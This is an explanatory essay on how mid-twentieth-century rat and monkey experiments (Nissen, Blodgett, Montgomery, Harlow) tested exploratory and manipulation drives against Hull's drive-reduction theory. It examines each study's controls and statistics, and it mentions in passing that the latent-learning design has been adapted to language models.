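# How experiments on animals established exploratory and curiosity drives, and which of their standards apply to AI systems

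## What did drive-reduction theory claim?

An exploratory drive is a proposed internal state that moves an animal to approach and inspect new places or objects. Psychologists began to argue for such a drive in the 1920s. Over the next four decades, they ran experiments in which rats explored mazes and monkeys solved mechanical puzzles, or worked to look at things, without getting food, water or relief from pain in return. Some spoke of curiosity instead, and the psychologist Daniel Berlyne built a theory of it around properties of stimuli such as novelty and surprisingness. The experiments drew attention largely because they seemed to conflict with drive-reduction theory, then the most influential account of what moves animals to act and learn. The experimenters also developed controls for testing whether an animal explores for the sake of exploring or for some other reward, and the same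 question now arises about trained AI systems.

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, gave the theory its best-known form in his book *Principles of Behavior* (1943). Roughly, he held that bodily needs put an animal into a state of drive, that drive makes the animal active, and that the animal learns whichever responses reduce the drive. For example, a hungry rat wanders around a box, happens to press a lever, gets food and becomes less hungry. The next time it is hungry in that box, it presses the lever sooner.

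### Need, drive and reinforcement

A need is a bodily lack or excess, such as a lack of water, that threatens survival. A need commonly produces a drive, an internal state that energises behaviour. According to Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci's *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, Hull traced drives to four basic needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. Sex fits the definition of a need only loosely, since an animal can live without it. Robert Woodworth brought the word "drive" into American psychology in 1918. He took it from mechanics, where a machine's drive is the energy that makes it go, according to Young and Brown's encyclopaedia article *Drives*.

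Need and drive usually rise together, but not always. Brown, a psychologist broadly sympathetic to Hull, collected exceptions in the textbook *The Motivation of Behavior* (1961). If a rat gets no food, its need, judged by lost weight, grows until it dies. Its drive, judged by how often it will cross an electrified grid to reach food, rises for two or three days and then falls, probably because the rat has become too weak to cross. An animal short of a vitamin may show no extra activity. If a surgeon has opened an animal's gullet so that the water it swallows never reaches the stomach, the animal still stops drinking for a while, even though it needs water as much as before.

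Experimenters raised drives mostly by deprivation, which means withholding something for a measured time. Satiation is the opposite process, in which a response declines as the animal gets more of what it was responding for. In a 1947 experiment that Brown describes, Siegel kept groups of rats, 60 animals in all, without water for 6, 12, 24 or 48 hours and then measured how much they drank in five minutes. The longer the deprivation, the more they drank, though each added hour made less difference. Earlier tests with the electrified grid had suggested instead that thirst declines after 24 hours. Reasonable measures of the same drive disagreed often enough that Brown counted this among the field's standing problems.

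A reinforcer is any consequence that makes the response before it more likely. B. F. Skinner, the other leading behaviourist of the period, was content with a definition close to this one: if food increases the rate of lever pressing, food is a reinforcer, and there is no need to ask why. Hull did ask why, and he answered that reinforcers work by reducing drives. Ryan and colleagues point out that this made him concerned with the nature of the organism in a way that Skinner, on principle, was not. Hull's answer could also be refuted. If someone found a consequence that strengthened responses without reducing any drive, Skinner could add it to the list of reinforcers, but Hull would have to explain it or give up his claim.

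Experiments with saccharin posed an early challenge to the theory. Rats learn a simple response more readily for water sweetened with saccharin than for plain water, although saccharin has no food value and the sweetened water quenches thirst no better. Critics took this as evidence that learning does not require drive reduction. Brown replied that the experiments showed only that the two liquids reduce *need* equally. A sweet taste stimulates the mouth and throat more strongly, and signals from there help to stop an animal eating, so saccharin might lower the hunger drive without nourishing the body any better. He admitted that nobody knew whether this was the mechanism. The reply is coherent, but if drive can fall while need stays the same, anyone who claims that drive has fallen must have some way of telling that it has.

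### How could anyone tell that a drive was present?

Psychologists inferred drives from behavior, since nobody had observed one directly. Brown explains the inference with a rat that runs down the same alley three times, faster each time. The alley has not changed, so something about the rat, factor X, must have. But saying that the rat ran faster because it had more X explains nothing if the faster running is the only evidence for more X. Brown's example of this error is the herding instinct, which social scientists inferred from the fact that sheep herd and then used to explain why they herd.

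The way out is to define X by something other than the behaviour one wants to explain. Brown allows four kinds of evidence:

- the animal's earlier treatment, such as 48 hours without food against 4;
- its behaviour in some other situation, such as how much it moves about in an activity cage;
- a bodily measurement, such as blood sugar;
- the stimuli acting on it at the time, such as the strength of an electric shock.

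Any of these avoids the circularity, but none of them shows that X deserves the name "drive". Brown remarks that one could define a man's drive as the length of his nose, and that every observer with a ruler would agree on the result. The definition would be precise but worthless unless men with longer noses also behaved as if they were more strongly motivated.

Brown asked what a condition has to do before psychologists may call it motivational. The most widely accepted criterion was that it should energise many different responses. Food deprivation qualifies, since it often intensifies running, sniffing, exploring, clawing, biting and even drinking. Brown said a rise in a single response is not enough, because learning or expectation could also produce it. A second criterion was that removing the condition teaches a new response. If an albino rat presses a lever that immediately turns off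 an intense light, and then presses more often, the light counts as motivating. Psychologists also counted a condition as motivating if its onset suppressed responses, as a burn stops a child from reaching for a lit match. Finally, some psychologists used the label when nothing else seemed to fit. Brown thought this the least satisfactory practice, since it names a cause by exclusion.

To establish an exploratory drive by these criteria, researchers would have to show more than that rats explore. They would have to show, for instance, that keeping rats from exploring for a measured time changes several of their responses, or that rats learn a new response when the reward is a chance to explore.

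### Habit multiplied by drive

Hull's central rule says how drive and learning combine:

E = D × H

Here H is habit strength, the strength of the learned connection between a situation and a response. D is drive. E, the excitatory potential, is the resulting tendency to make the response. It determines, among other things, how quickly the animal responds and how long it keeps responding after the reward stops. *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, Hull's revised statement of 1949, added further multipliers to the formula. In that version, habit strength grows with each reinforced trial towards a ceiling of 1.

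Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that a rat has learned to press a lever and its habit strength is 0.5. A day without food has raised its drive to 40 on some arbitrary scale. Its tendency to press is then

0.5 × 40 = 20.

Now let it eat as much as it wants, and suppose that this brings drive to zero:

0.5 × 0 = 0.

The sated rat still has a habit strength of 0.5, so it has forgotten nothing, but it will not press. Hull multiplied habit strength by drive to separate what an animal has learned from what it does at the moment. If he had added them, the sated rat would have kept a tendency of 0.5 and might have gone on pressing a little.

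Experiments gave this some support. In a 1945 study that Brown reports, Koch and Daniel trained 32 rats to press a bar after 22 hours without food, then fed them until they were fully satiated. The median rat then pressed once before stopping for five minutes. In 1951, Yamaguchi trained separate groups of rats after 3, 12, 24, 48 and 72 hours without food, then stopped rewarding presses with food and counted how many times the rats pressed before giving up. The groups averaged 14.9, 15.8, 24.4, 32.2 and 40.0 presses, respectively. The increase fits the formula, though Brown cautions that the hungrier rats may also have formed stronger habits, so drive may not explain all of it.

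The arithmetic itself has limited meaning. Brown thought psychologists could in principle rank animals by drive, as geologists rank minerals by hardness. But they had no operation for adding one drive to another, as one can add lengths by laying two rulers end to end, so a statement such as "this rat has twice the drive of that one" had no clear meaning. Brown doubted that anyone would ever find such an operation, but he thought an indirect method, like the one physicists use for density, might eventually yield satisfactory figures.

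A more serious complication is that Hull's theory has only one drive, D. It has no direction, unlike the hunger drive of ordinary speech, which sends animals to food, or the thirst drive, which sends them to water. Hunger, thirst, pain and cold all add to D, which multiplies whatever habits and inborn tendencies the situation calls up, and the habits determine the direction of behavior. Brown therefore preferred to speak of many sources of a single drive.

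So feeding a rat does not guarantee that D is zero. If the invented rat is full but slightly thirsty, and thirst contributes a drive of 10, its tendency to press the lever for food is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is lower than before but not zero. Sexual arousal, an uncomfortable temperature or fear caused by the experimenter would have a similar effect. An experimenter who wants to test the theory on an animal without drive therefore has to eliminate every source of drive at once, and a defender of the theory can nearly always suggest one that the experimenter overlooked.

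The inference is no safer when the sated animal stays still. Hull supposed that each need also produces its own internal sensations, such as stomach contractions in hunger, and that animals can learn to respond to them. A rat that learned to press a lever while its stomach was contracting may stop when it is full because that cue is gone, whether or not its general drive has fallen. Some theorists proposed to explain all the effects of deprivation through such cues, without any concept of drive. By 1949 Hull claimed only that at least some drive conditions tend "partially" to activate habits learned under other drive conditions.

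Hull's formula applies to unlearned tendencies as well as learned ones. A rat with an inborn tendency to sniff at new objects should therefore sniff more when it is hungry, and should still sniff somewhat when it is fed but thirsty, so exploration alone is compatible with the theory.

### Behaviour that meets no obvious need

Most animal behavior, and nearly all human behavior, reduces no bodily need at the time. Hull had two explanations for this, and both start from needs that some earlier event reduced.

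A secondary reinforcer is a neutral event that has become reinforcing by being paired with food or another primary reward. If a click always comes just before a food pellet, the click will eventually strengthen the responses that produce it. Hull's 1949 statement requires that the pairing occur "repeatedly and consistently", and it allows a secondary reinforcer to make another neutral event reinforcing in turn, so long chains can form with food only at the end. Money is the usual human example. Ryan and colleagues explain that a secondary reinforcer gradually loses its effect if it is never again paired with the reduction of a primary drive. On this account, a click also supplies no drive of its own, so a rat with no drive from any source should not work for clicks either.

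Learned drives fill that gap. A neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies the onset of a drive, and then an abrupt fall in it, comes to arouse a drive by itself. Fear is the standard example. A rat that hears a tone before each of a series of electric shocks comes to fear the tone. It will then learn a response that turns the tone off, such as pressing a lever, even if the shocks have stopped for good, because silence reduces the fear. An observer who didn't know about the shocks would see only a rat pressing a lever to end a harmless sound, but the theory can fully explain the behavior from the rat's history.

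These two additions let the theory explain a great many behaviours, perhaps too many. When an animal's response served no visible need, a defender could propose that the animal had once met something similar alongside food, or that the strange apparatus frightened it and moving about relieved the fear. Either proposal may well be true of a particular animal, but it becomes circular in the way Brown described if the only evidence for the past reward or the present fear is the behaviour being explained.

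### What the theory rules out

Still, Hull's theory predicts that an animal will not learn and keep a new response if it has no current need, nothing to fear, and no history of reward for the response or its result. A new response cannot draw on an existing habit, so it must be reinforced by a fall in a drive or by an event whose power to reinforce derives from such a fall. The theory also predicts that an animal whose drive is truly zero will do nothing at all.

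It matters whether the animal keeps responding. An animal that briefly learns to press a lever for a sight or sound might do so because the sight or sound resembles things that once accompanied food. Without further food, the effect should fade. If the response persists over many sessions, or grows stronger, that explanation becomes much harder to defend.

The only defense left was to add more drives to the list. Brown notes that some authors already counted the withholding of opportunities to play, be active or explore among the primary sources of drive, alongside the withholding of food. This keeps the formula intact but gives up the link between reinforcement and survival, since no one had identified a bodily lack that exploring an unfamiliar maze relieves. Its proponents must also say what decreases when the animal explores, and measure it by something other than the exploration itself.

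## Did rats explore and learn without food, water or escape from pain?

Rats did both. They put off eating to explore, crossed an electrified grid to reach a new place, learned the layout of a maze before anyone fed them in it, and learned to choose a path that led only to another maze. Drive-reduction theory can account for the exploring more easily than the learning.

### Exploring before eating

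Willard Small, who published notes on the development of young white rats in 1899, thought that they showed a curiosity with no direct link to feeding or reproduction. In 1925, John Dashiell described keeping rats without food for 24 hours and then returning them to their home cages, which now had fresh bedding. Food was openly available, but the rats first spent a while exploring over and through the bedding. *Knowledge and surprise* (Nagel, 2023) quotes both men.

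Henry Nissen saw similar behavior at Columbia University. In a 1930 paper that Warden (1931) reprinted in *Animal Motivation*, he reported that a rat will hurriedly but thoroughly explore even its old, unaltered cage after only ten or fifteen minutes away. When he put sexually vigorous males into an unfamiliar place with a female, they usually explored before they tried to mate, sometimes for ten minutes or more.

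In these observations, rats explored for a time before satisfying a known drive. Hull's theory can explain this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hungry rat has a drive of 40, an inborn tendency of 0.6 to sniff at fresh bedding, and a habit strength of 0.5 for eating from its dish. Multiplying the tendency and the habit strength by the drive gives 24 for sniffing and 20 for eating, so the rat sniffs first. As the bedding becomes familiar, the tendency to sniff falls and the rat eats. On this account hunger energises the exploring, so there is no reason to add a separate exploratory drive.

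Carl Warden, who directed the Columbia research, distrusted any method that makes an animal choose between two incentives. Such a test has to arouse two internal states at once, and the two may affect each other. Also, nobody knew how many hours without food were equivalent to a given amount of another deprivation. Nissen agreed that an uncontrolled observation of this kind was weak evidence, but he took it as a hint that exploring is more than restlessness.

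### Crossing a grid to explore

Warden and T. N. Jenkins had devised another method in 1924. A rat starts in one compartment and can reach the next only by crossing a grid that delivers a shock of fixed strength. Beyond the grid the experimenter puts food, water, a possible mate or the rat's own litter. After each crossing the rat gets a moment with the incentive, such as a nibble of food, and then the experimenter lifts the rat back to the start. The score is the number of crossings in 20 minutes.

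Nissen replaced the small incentive box with one built for exploring, based on Dashiell's design. It had passages four inches wide, with 32 squares of floor. He heaped wood shavings at the back, added blocks of wood, corks and a rubber mat, and made two of the walls out of wire mesh. His subjects were 20 male albino rats about 185 days old. They came straight from cages with plenty of food, water and room to move about, and they had lived apart from females for about 35 days, by which time the male sex drive is fairly weak. Each rat made five practice crossings, with a shock only on the fifth, and spent ten seconds in the new box after each of the last two practice crossings. In the test, it spent eight to ten seconds there after every crossing, long enough to run over 5 to 15 squares.

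The 20 rats made 120 crossings, an average of 6.00. Nissen compared them with three other groups of male rats of the same age. One group could cross to food but was not hungry, and another could cross to water but was not thirsty. The third group, whose sex drive was at its height, could cross only to a small empty box. The table shows these results with the averages that Warden used to rank the other drives. Warden left out an even higher average, 28.3 crossings by mothers with their first litters, because those rats were younger than the standard age.

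| Beyond the grid | State of the rats | Average crossings in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Own litter | Mothers, about 15 hours after giving birth | 22.4 |
| Water | One day without water | 20.4 |
| Food | Three days without food | 18.2 |
| Rat of the opposite sex | Sex drive at its height | 13.8 |
| Box to explore | Fed and watered | 6.0 |
| Water | Not thirsty | 3.7 |
| Small empty box | Males, sex drive at its height | 3.0 |
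| Food | Not hungry | 2.7 |

Nissen argued that an animal with a mere urge to move about would have no reason to keep taking shocks, since it could move about where it was. If it crossed repeatedly, he reasoned, something on the other side attracted it. His evidence was only moderately strong. He estimated the chance that the explorers' true average was higher than the food group's at about 98 in 100, and higher than the water group's at about 92 in 100. He said that this suggested an exploratory drive without proving one. The rats also differed a great deal. One made 23 of the 120 crossings, and without it the average would have been about 5.1.

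The chance was better than 99 in 100 for the comparison with the empty-box group, but Nissen thought this comparison the least informative of the three, because the two groups differed in their internal state as well as in what lay beyond the grid. Another confound in all three comparisons is that the exploration box had about six times as much floor as the usual apparatus, so it offered space to run as well as things to inspect. Nissen answered that his rats got plenty of exercise in their cages and that the starting compartment, ten inches in each direction, already let them move freely.

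A bigger gap is that Nissen tested exploration in only one condition and never varied the supposed drive. For thirst, the Columbia group tested rats after 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 days without water and found that crossings rose to a peak at one day and then fell. This links the crossings to something the experimenter did to the animal beforehand, which is one of the kinds of evidence Brown required. Nissen had considered first shutting the rats in a small opaque box, which he expected would raise their scores. But the box would also have kept them from moving, so he could not have told an urge to explore from an urge to exercise.

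Warden accepted the exploratory drive with some reservations and ranked it last of the five he compared. According to Young and Brown, he defined a drive as persisting goal-oriented behaviour. Exploring fits that definition awkwardly because it usually has no particular goal, but Warden suggested that Nissen's box had supplied one. The low score is also hard to interpret, because each visit used up some of the novelty that was supposed to attract the rats, whereas a nibble of food does much less to satisfy a rat that has not eaten for three days. The rats made 40 per cent of their crossings in the first five minutes and 17 per cent in the last five.

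When the Columbia experimenters measured other drives, they gave each rat practice crossings partly to exhaust its interest in the apparatus, because in the first few crossings rats investigated the compartment before attending to the food or water. In Nissen's preliminary work, however, rats that had never been inside the exploration box often did not try to cross at all. Rats would take a shock to return to a place they had briefly sampled, but there is no sign that they would take one to reach a place they knew nothing about.

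Nissen offered two guesses about where the tendency to explore came from. One was that sense organs need stimulation as muscles need exercise. The other was that hunger in early life makes a young animal move around, it finds food in new places, and novelty becomes attractive by association. The second guess would make exploration a product of feeding, much as Hull's followers later argued, and Nissen's experiment doesn't rule it out.

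Warden had designed the method to keep learning out of the measurement. He pointed out that many chance influences affect learning scores over weeks of training, and that an animal may be too hungry to learn well. The grid is therefore a cleaner test of motivation. But Hull's central claim, which he published in full 13 years after Nissen's paper, was about what makes animals learn, and Nissen's rats had almost nothing to learn.

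### Learning a maze without reward

Hugh Blodgett, at Berkeley, showed that rats learn about a maze even when they find no food in it. In an experiment published in 1929, he ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points and counted each entry into a blind alley as an error. A control group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group found no food for six days and ate in the home cage about two hours after each run. Its errors hardly fell. On the seventh day these rats found food at the end of the maze, and on the next run they made far fewer errors. A third group, which first found food on the third day, improved just as abruptly.

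Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with more rats and a maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it from the eleventh day on. For the first ten days, the third group made about as many errors as the rats that never found food. The day after its first feeding, it made about as few as the rats that had found food from the start.

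Blodgett called this latent learning, or learning that takes place without reward and shows in behaviour only once a reward is introduced. The inference depends on the control group, whose early trials show that rats normally improve only a little after a single feeding. If the unfed rats had learned nothing in their first days, they should have improved just as gradually once they were fed. Instead, they made most of the improvement at once, so they must already have known a good deal about which alleys were blind.

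The rats were about as hungry the day after the first feeding as the day before it, so in Hull's terms drive (D) had not changed, and a sudden change in behaviour would have to come from habit strength (H). But H was supposed to grow gradually and only with reinforcement. Hull's formula already separated learning from performance in a rat that stops pressing a lever once it is full. Latent learning called for another separation, between what a hungry animal knows and what it has reason to do. Even if a hungry rat knows where the blind alleys are, it has little reason to avoid them when there is no food at the end of the maze.

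These results can be explained without an exploratory drive. Blodgett's rats were hungry, and hunger may have been what kept them moving. They learned the maze as they moved through it, but the experiment didn't measure whether they wanted to see more of it. A rat could learn a lot about its surroundings without any motive to do so, much as a passenger learns a bus route. The early trials also weren't wholly free of reward, since each run ended with the experimenter taking the rat out of the maze, and a meal followed within hours.

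Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, trained rats in a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. The rats ate and drank their fill before every session. They made four runs a day for seven days, two to each side, and after every run went into a cage with other rats. The experimenters then made half the rats hungry and half thirsty. On the first trial after this change, the hungry rats went left, and the thirsty rats right, more often than chance would predict.

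Company in the cage was a mild reward, but it followed runs to both sides equally, so it could not have taught the rats which side had food. The result is therefore hard to explain as a habit strengthened by drive reduction. It still gives no evidence of curiosity, because the rats plausibly ran for company and noticed the food and water on the way. The latent-learning design isolates knowledge that a subject does not use until it is rewarded for doing so, and in 2026 researchers adapted the design to isolate such knowledge in language models.

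### Exploration that fades and returns

In the early 1950s K. C. Montgomery tried to show that exploration behaves like a drive. Maze experimenters had long noticed that a rat that turns left at a T-junction on one trial tends to turn right on the next, even if neither side holds a reward, and Montgomery used this habit as part of his evidence. According to Hull's theory, the rat switches because making a response leaves a temporary reluctance to repeat it, similar to fatigue.

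In 1952 Montgomery tested whether rats alternate between the arms of a maze because they tire of making the same turn or because they avoid the place they have just seen. He used a cross-shaped maze that he could make rats enter from opposite ends. Suppose a rat enters from the south and turns left, into the west arm, and on the next trial enters from the north. If it is tired of turning left, it will turn right, back into the west arm. If it is avoiding the place it has just seen, it will turn left again, into the east arm. Montgomery's rats tended to go to the arm they had not just visited, although this meant repeating the same turn. Alternation therefore depends on what the rat has seen, and fatigue with a movement cannot explain it.

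Montgomery interpreted this alternation as exploration of the less familiar arm. In 1953, Murray Glanzer proposed instead that the rat tires of the stimuli it has just been exposed to, which he called stimulus satiation. In a maze with two arms, avoiding the familiar arm means entering the less familiar one, so alternation fits both accounts equally well.

Montgomery also measured exploration directly by putting rats into simple enclosed mazes and counting the sections they entered over time. The count was highest at the beginning, fell during the session, and partly recovered after the rats rested outside the maze. Hunger similarly falls as an animal eats and returns some hours later.

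A rat might slow down because it is tired. To check, Montgomery (1953) let rats explore one maze and then a second that was more or less similar in brightness. The more alike the two mazes were, the less the rats explored the second, whereas fatigue would have slowed them equally in every second maze. In another experiment that year, he restricted some rats' movement before the test, and they explored no more than the others. A shortage of exercise therefore does not seem to increase rats' drive to explore, as Nissen had worried it might when he chose not to confine his animals.

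Montgomery's third experiment of 1953 bears on Hull's idea of a general drive, D. If hunger and thirst both add to a single D, and D multiplies inborn tendencies, then hungry or thirsty rats should explore more. Dashiell had found in 1925 that hungry rats covered more ground in his apparatus than fed ones, but Montgomery found that both hunger and thirst reduced exploration. A defender of Hull could reply that the hungry rats were busy with competing responses, such as searching for food where they had last found it. But the theory would then be compatible with either result, so an increase in exploration under hunger would be only weak evidence for it.

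Rats' exploration of a maze fades and recovers much as hunger does, but this pattern does not identify a state inside the rat. Montgomery could change how much a rat explored by changing the time since it had last seen a maze, which gave him something like the deprivation curve that Nissen lacked. But his supposedly independent evidence for a drive came from exploration of the same kind of maze as the behaviour he wanted to explain. Brown's stricter test was whether a supposed drive could also lead an animal to learn a new response.

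### New responses learned for a chance to explore

Montgomery tested this in 1954. He gave rats as much food and water as they wanted and trained them in a Y-shaped maze. One arm was a dead end, and the other led to a large maze based on Dashiell's design. The rats learned to take the arm that led to the large maze. When Montgomery switched which arm led there, the rats changed their choices too.

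The reversal rules out several simple explanations. A rat may prefer turning left, or may like the smell or lighting of one arm, but such a preference would not follow the maze when the experimenter moved it. In 1955 Montgomery and Marshall Segall went on to test rats on a black-white discrimination. The rats learned to pick the correct brightness when their only reward was access to a maze to explore. Brightness was an arbitrary signal for that reward, as it would be in an experiment with food.

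Hull's theory rules out learning and keeping a new response without a need, and these rats came close to doing that. They had no obvious need, but the experiment does not show that they had nothing to fear. The small dead-end arm also confined them more closely than the large maze and gave them less to inspect, so either difference could explain what they learned.

Arlo Myers and Neal Miller found further evidence while testing whether hunger could give rise to a learned drive. Miller, a colleague of Hull's at Yale, had already shown in 1948 that rats will learn a new response to get out of a compartment where they once received shocks, which is the standard demonstration of learned fear. In the hunger experiment, hungry rats went from one compartment to a distinctively different one that contained food. Myers and Miller then fed the rats fully and tested whether the animals would learn to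 press a bar that opened the door between the two. If the first compartment had come to arouse a learned hunger, the rats should work to leave it even when full.

The rats learned to press the bar, but control rats that had never been hungry or fed in the apparatus learned about as well. Without that control group, the results would have looked like a clear demonstration of a learned hunger drive. Myers and Miller reported in 1954 that they had failed to find one and that something else, which they called "exploration" (their quotation marks), had motivated the learning. The result carries extra weight because it went against the hypothesis they had set out to confirm, and because Miller was a leading advocate of drive reduction.

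Myers and Miller kept the language of drives. They argued that if a tendency to explore can produce learning, wear off and recover, as hunger does, these parallels would help to justify putting it in the same class. In their experiment, exploration did lose its power to reward when trials were close together. *Visual stimulus complexity and food vs. food alone as rewards for rats* cites this finding as a reason for caution about a 1963 study by Sackett, Lee and Treat. In that study, rats reared with little to see or hear would go to food in a T-maze if it lay in a checkerboard-patterned box but not if it lay in a plainer one, whereas normally reared rats went to the food in either case. Because its trials were close together, the reward value of the patterns may have been changing during the test.

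Rapid fading also makes the results harder to interpret. Responses that fade when a reward stops coming often partly return after a rest. So both a drive and a secondary reinforcer that is losing its effect should produce a drop within a session followed by partial recovery. Only tests over many days can separate the two explanations, since responses that depend on a secondary reinforcer should recover a little less each time.

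In 1955 George Kish put mice in a dark box with a bar and recorded how often they touched it when nothing happened. When each touch then turned on a dim light, the mice touched the bar more often. Melvin Marx and two colleagues reported a similar result with rats that year, also after first measuring how often the animals pressed in the dark when pressing had no effect. The light met no bodily need and gave the animals no more room to run in.

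Any animal in a small box will sometimes touch a bar, so only the increase over the baseline in the dark needs explaining. That increase could occur because light makes the animal more active in general, so that it bumps into the bar more often. An experimenter can test for this by giving other animals the same amount of light regardless of what they do. If only the animals that control the light press more, then the light is reinforcing the pressing. Brown described albino rats learning to press a lever to turn an intense light off, so a theory of exploration would have to explain why dim light attracts these animals but glaring light repels them, and at what intensity the change occurs.

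## Did monkeys solve puzzles for no reward?

Monkeys in Harry Harlow's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin learned to take mechanical puzzles apart without a food or water reward. Harlow concluded that they had a "manipulation drive" to handle objects and take them apart. His experiments are good evidence that monkeys learn without such rewards. They are weaker evidence for a separate drive, and weaker still for the popular claim that food rewards damage a monkey's performance.

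Harlow began studying monkeys partly by chance. He joined the university in 1930 intending to study rats, but he had no decent laboratory for them, so he observed lemurs, monkeys and apes at the zoo in Madison instead. The change of animal mattered for studying exploration because a monkey can sit still and explore an object with its hands. A rat explores mostly by going somewhere, which is why Nissen could not easily tell an urge to inspect things from an urge to run.

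### The assembled and the unassembled puzzle

Harlow and two other psychologists, Margaret Kuenne Harlow and Donald Meyer, gave monkeys a three-part puzzle and published the results as *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (1950). A pin held a hook in place, and the hook held shut a hasp, a hinged metal strap like the one on a shed door. A monkey had to pull out the pin, then free the hook, then lift the hasp.

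Four of the eight rhesus monkeys in the experiment had an assembled puzzle in their cages for twelve days. The other four, matched with the first, had an unassembled puzzle for the same twelve days, so they could handle the same hardware but had nothing to solve. On days 13 and 14 the experimenters observed both groups in short sessions. Nobody had shown the monkeys how to solve the puzzle or fed them for solving it.

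The monkeys that had lived with the assembled puzzle solved it better than the others. In the AbeBooks extract from his popular book *Drive*, Daniel Pink writes that on those two days the monkeys solved the puzzle in under sixty seconds two-thirds of the time. He doesn't compare this figure with the control group's, but it presumably describes the four monkeys that had practised.

The control group helps rule out the possibility that the monkeys did better on day 13 than on day 1 only because they had stopped being wary of the puzzle in their cage. Welker reported such wariness in 1956 in young chimpanzees, which did not approach or explore novel objects until they had been exposed to them for a long time. The control monkeys had also had twelve days to get used to the hardware, the cage and the people around them. They had plenty to pull and bite as well, so general practice at handling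 metal parts would have helped them too. The remaining difference is that only the first group had undone the fastenings in order.

This comparison shows that four monkeys had learned something, but not why they had worked at the puzzle, because neither group received food and both had something to handle. Harlow inferred their motive from the absence of any visible reward. However, visits from people may have been a reward. A solved puzzle stays open until a person closes it, so the first group may have had more visits, and caged monkeys may well like visitors. But visits would have done little to teach the monkeys which part to pull first unless they came soon after each solution.

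Errors are a better sign of learning here than solutions are. A monkey that tugs at random will open the puzzle sooner or later, since a wrong tug leaves everything as it was. Suppose that it always picks at random among the parts that are still closed, and count as an error every tug at a part that cannot yet move. With three parts closed, it needs three tugs on average to hit on the pin, and two of them are errors. It then needs two tugs to hit on the hook, one of them an error, and the hasp opens at the first tug. On average, then, it makes

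2 + 1 + 0 = 3 errors

for each solution. If excitement makes the monkey tug twice as fast, it will solve the puzzle in half the time but still make three errors. An average well below three means that the monkey knows something about the order.

The experiment used only eight monkeys, four of which had lived with the assembled puzzle. If that made no difference, those four would still turn out to be the best four solvers about once in 70 such experiments, because there are 70 ways to choose four monkeys from eight. If the experimenters matched the monkeys in pairs, the chance that all four practised monkeys would beat their partners by luck is 1 in 16. An experiment this small can detect a large effect, but it gives only a rough idea of how large the effect is and of how many other rhesus monkeys would behave the same way.

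Popular retellings often leave out this design. Ribbonfarm's *Drive by Dan Pink* (2010), a blog review of Pink's book, calls the study a "serendipitous accidental experiment". The experimenters may not have expected the monkeys to take to the puzzle so readily, but they deliberately matched four control monkeys and gave them unassembled puzzles. In Zviran's *Monkeys Driven by Non-Biological Intrinsic Drive*, an online summary, all eight monkeys get the same puzzle, which leaves no way to tell whether they learned to solve it or just got used to it over twelve days.

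### Six devices in the right order

Harlow published a second experiment in 1950, with a chain of six catches, clasps and levers that a monkey could open only in one order. Nagel reports that rhesus monkeys worked at it avidly until they could solve it with high accuracy. Luck is a much poorer explanation for success on this longer chain, because a monkey that tugs at random makes, by the same calculation as before, 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 15 errors on average before the last device opens. Restlessness cannot explain how a monkey opens all six in order with few mistakes, though it might explain how one often opens three.

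Harlow wrote that the learning curve "does not appear to differ in any way" from the usual curve for hungry or thirsty animals. This challenged Hull's followers, who took a curve of that shape to mean that something was reinforcing the monkeys' responses. In this case, the reinforcer was not food or water.

The curves for hungry and thirsty animals, however, came from other experiments with different tasks and apparatus, and many kinds of practice produce a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. The similarity suggests that the monkeys were learning in the ordinary way, but it does not show how strongly they were motivated. Zviran nonetheless concludes that the new drive is "not inferior" to hunger or to the pull of rewards. To test that, an experimenter would need monkeys that solved the same puzzle for food from the first day, or a common scale such as the Columbia group's count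 of grid crossings.

Monkeys in Harlow's laboratory would also repeatedly take a puzzle apart after an experimenter reassembled it. Rats lose interest in a new place much sooner, as Nissen's and Montgomery's did. Perhaps the species differ, or perhaps handling an object is more rewarding than inspecting a place. Either way, this persistence is evidence against secondary reinforcement from past meals, which should have faded as the monkeys kept solving the puzzle without getting food.

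But the monkeys' persistence is a problem for Harlow's term "drive", because an animal should slow down as its drive falls. The longer a monkey goes on with undiminished interest, the harder it is to say what its handling reduces. If it does slow down, a critic can say that it is tired or bored with the parts. Harlow put "satiation" in the title of his second 1950 paper, so he clearly saw that a proposed drive should be tested by whether the animal slows down. But nobody could measure a monkey's need to handle things in the way that hours without food measure hunger.

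### What food did

After the sessions on days 13 and 14, Harlow, Harlow and Meyer introduced food. According to Zviran, the monkeys now received raisins for solving the puzzle, but they made more errors and solved it less often.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that motives add up. If a manipulation drive added to Hull's single drive, as hunger and thirst do, then an appetite for raisins should have made the monkeys perform what they had learned more vigorously.

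A defender of Hull could answer that the raisins made the monkeys clumsy by triggering the wrong habit, and that their interest in the puzzle need not have changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a practised monkey has a habit strength of 0.6 for pulling the pin first and 0.2 for tearing at the hasp. Multiplying each by a drive of 20 gives tendencies of 12 and 4, so the monkey pulls the pin. If the raisins only raise the drive to 40, the tendencies become 24 and 8, and it still pulls the pin. But food is also a stimulus, and a monkey has a long history of grabbing at places where food is hidden. If the raisins also raise the strength of tearing at the hasp from 0.2 to 0.7, that tendency becomes 0.7 × 40 = 28, and the monkey goes for the hasp first.

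Something like this seems to happen in children. In a 2012 experiment, Frank-Crawford and colleagues gave a child either a bite of food or a plastic token for every ten seconds of play with a toy, and alternated the sessions so that each child served as its own control. Behaviorist Book Club's *Disruptive effects of contingent food on high-probability behavior*, a summary of the study for practitioners, attributes the result to food-seeking, saying that food given for play can suppress the play by prompting the child to seek more food. This explanation relies on distraction and does not assume that the toy has become less attractive.

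Some of the decline could also have come from the monkeys tiring of the puzzle, because they got food only after working at the same three parts for two weeks. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving raisins to half of the practised monkeys and no food to the rest, but with only four practised monkeys, this would compare two with two. If food had no effect and each of the four was equally likely to get better or worse, all four would get worse by chance one time in 16.

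Popular writers often read this result as an early case of rewards reducing interest. The University of Colorado's *Featured Book Review Drive* pairs Harlow's study with one in which Edward Deci paid people to solve puzzles. But Deci's solvers worked less after the pay stopped, whereas Harlow's monkeys did worse while they were still getting food. Only Deci's study directly tested whether a reward reduces interest after it ends.

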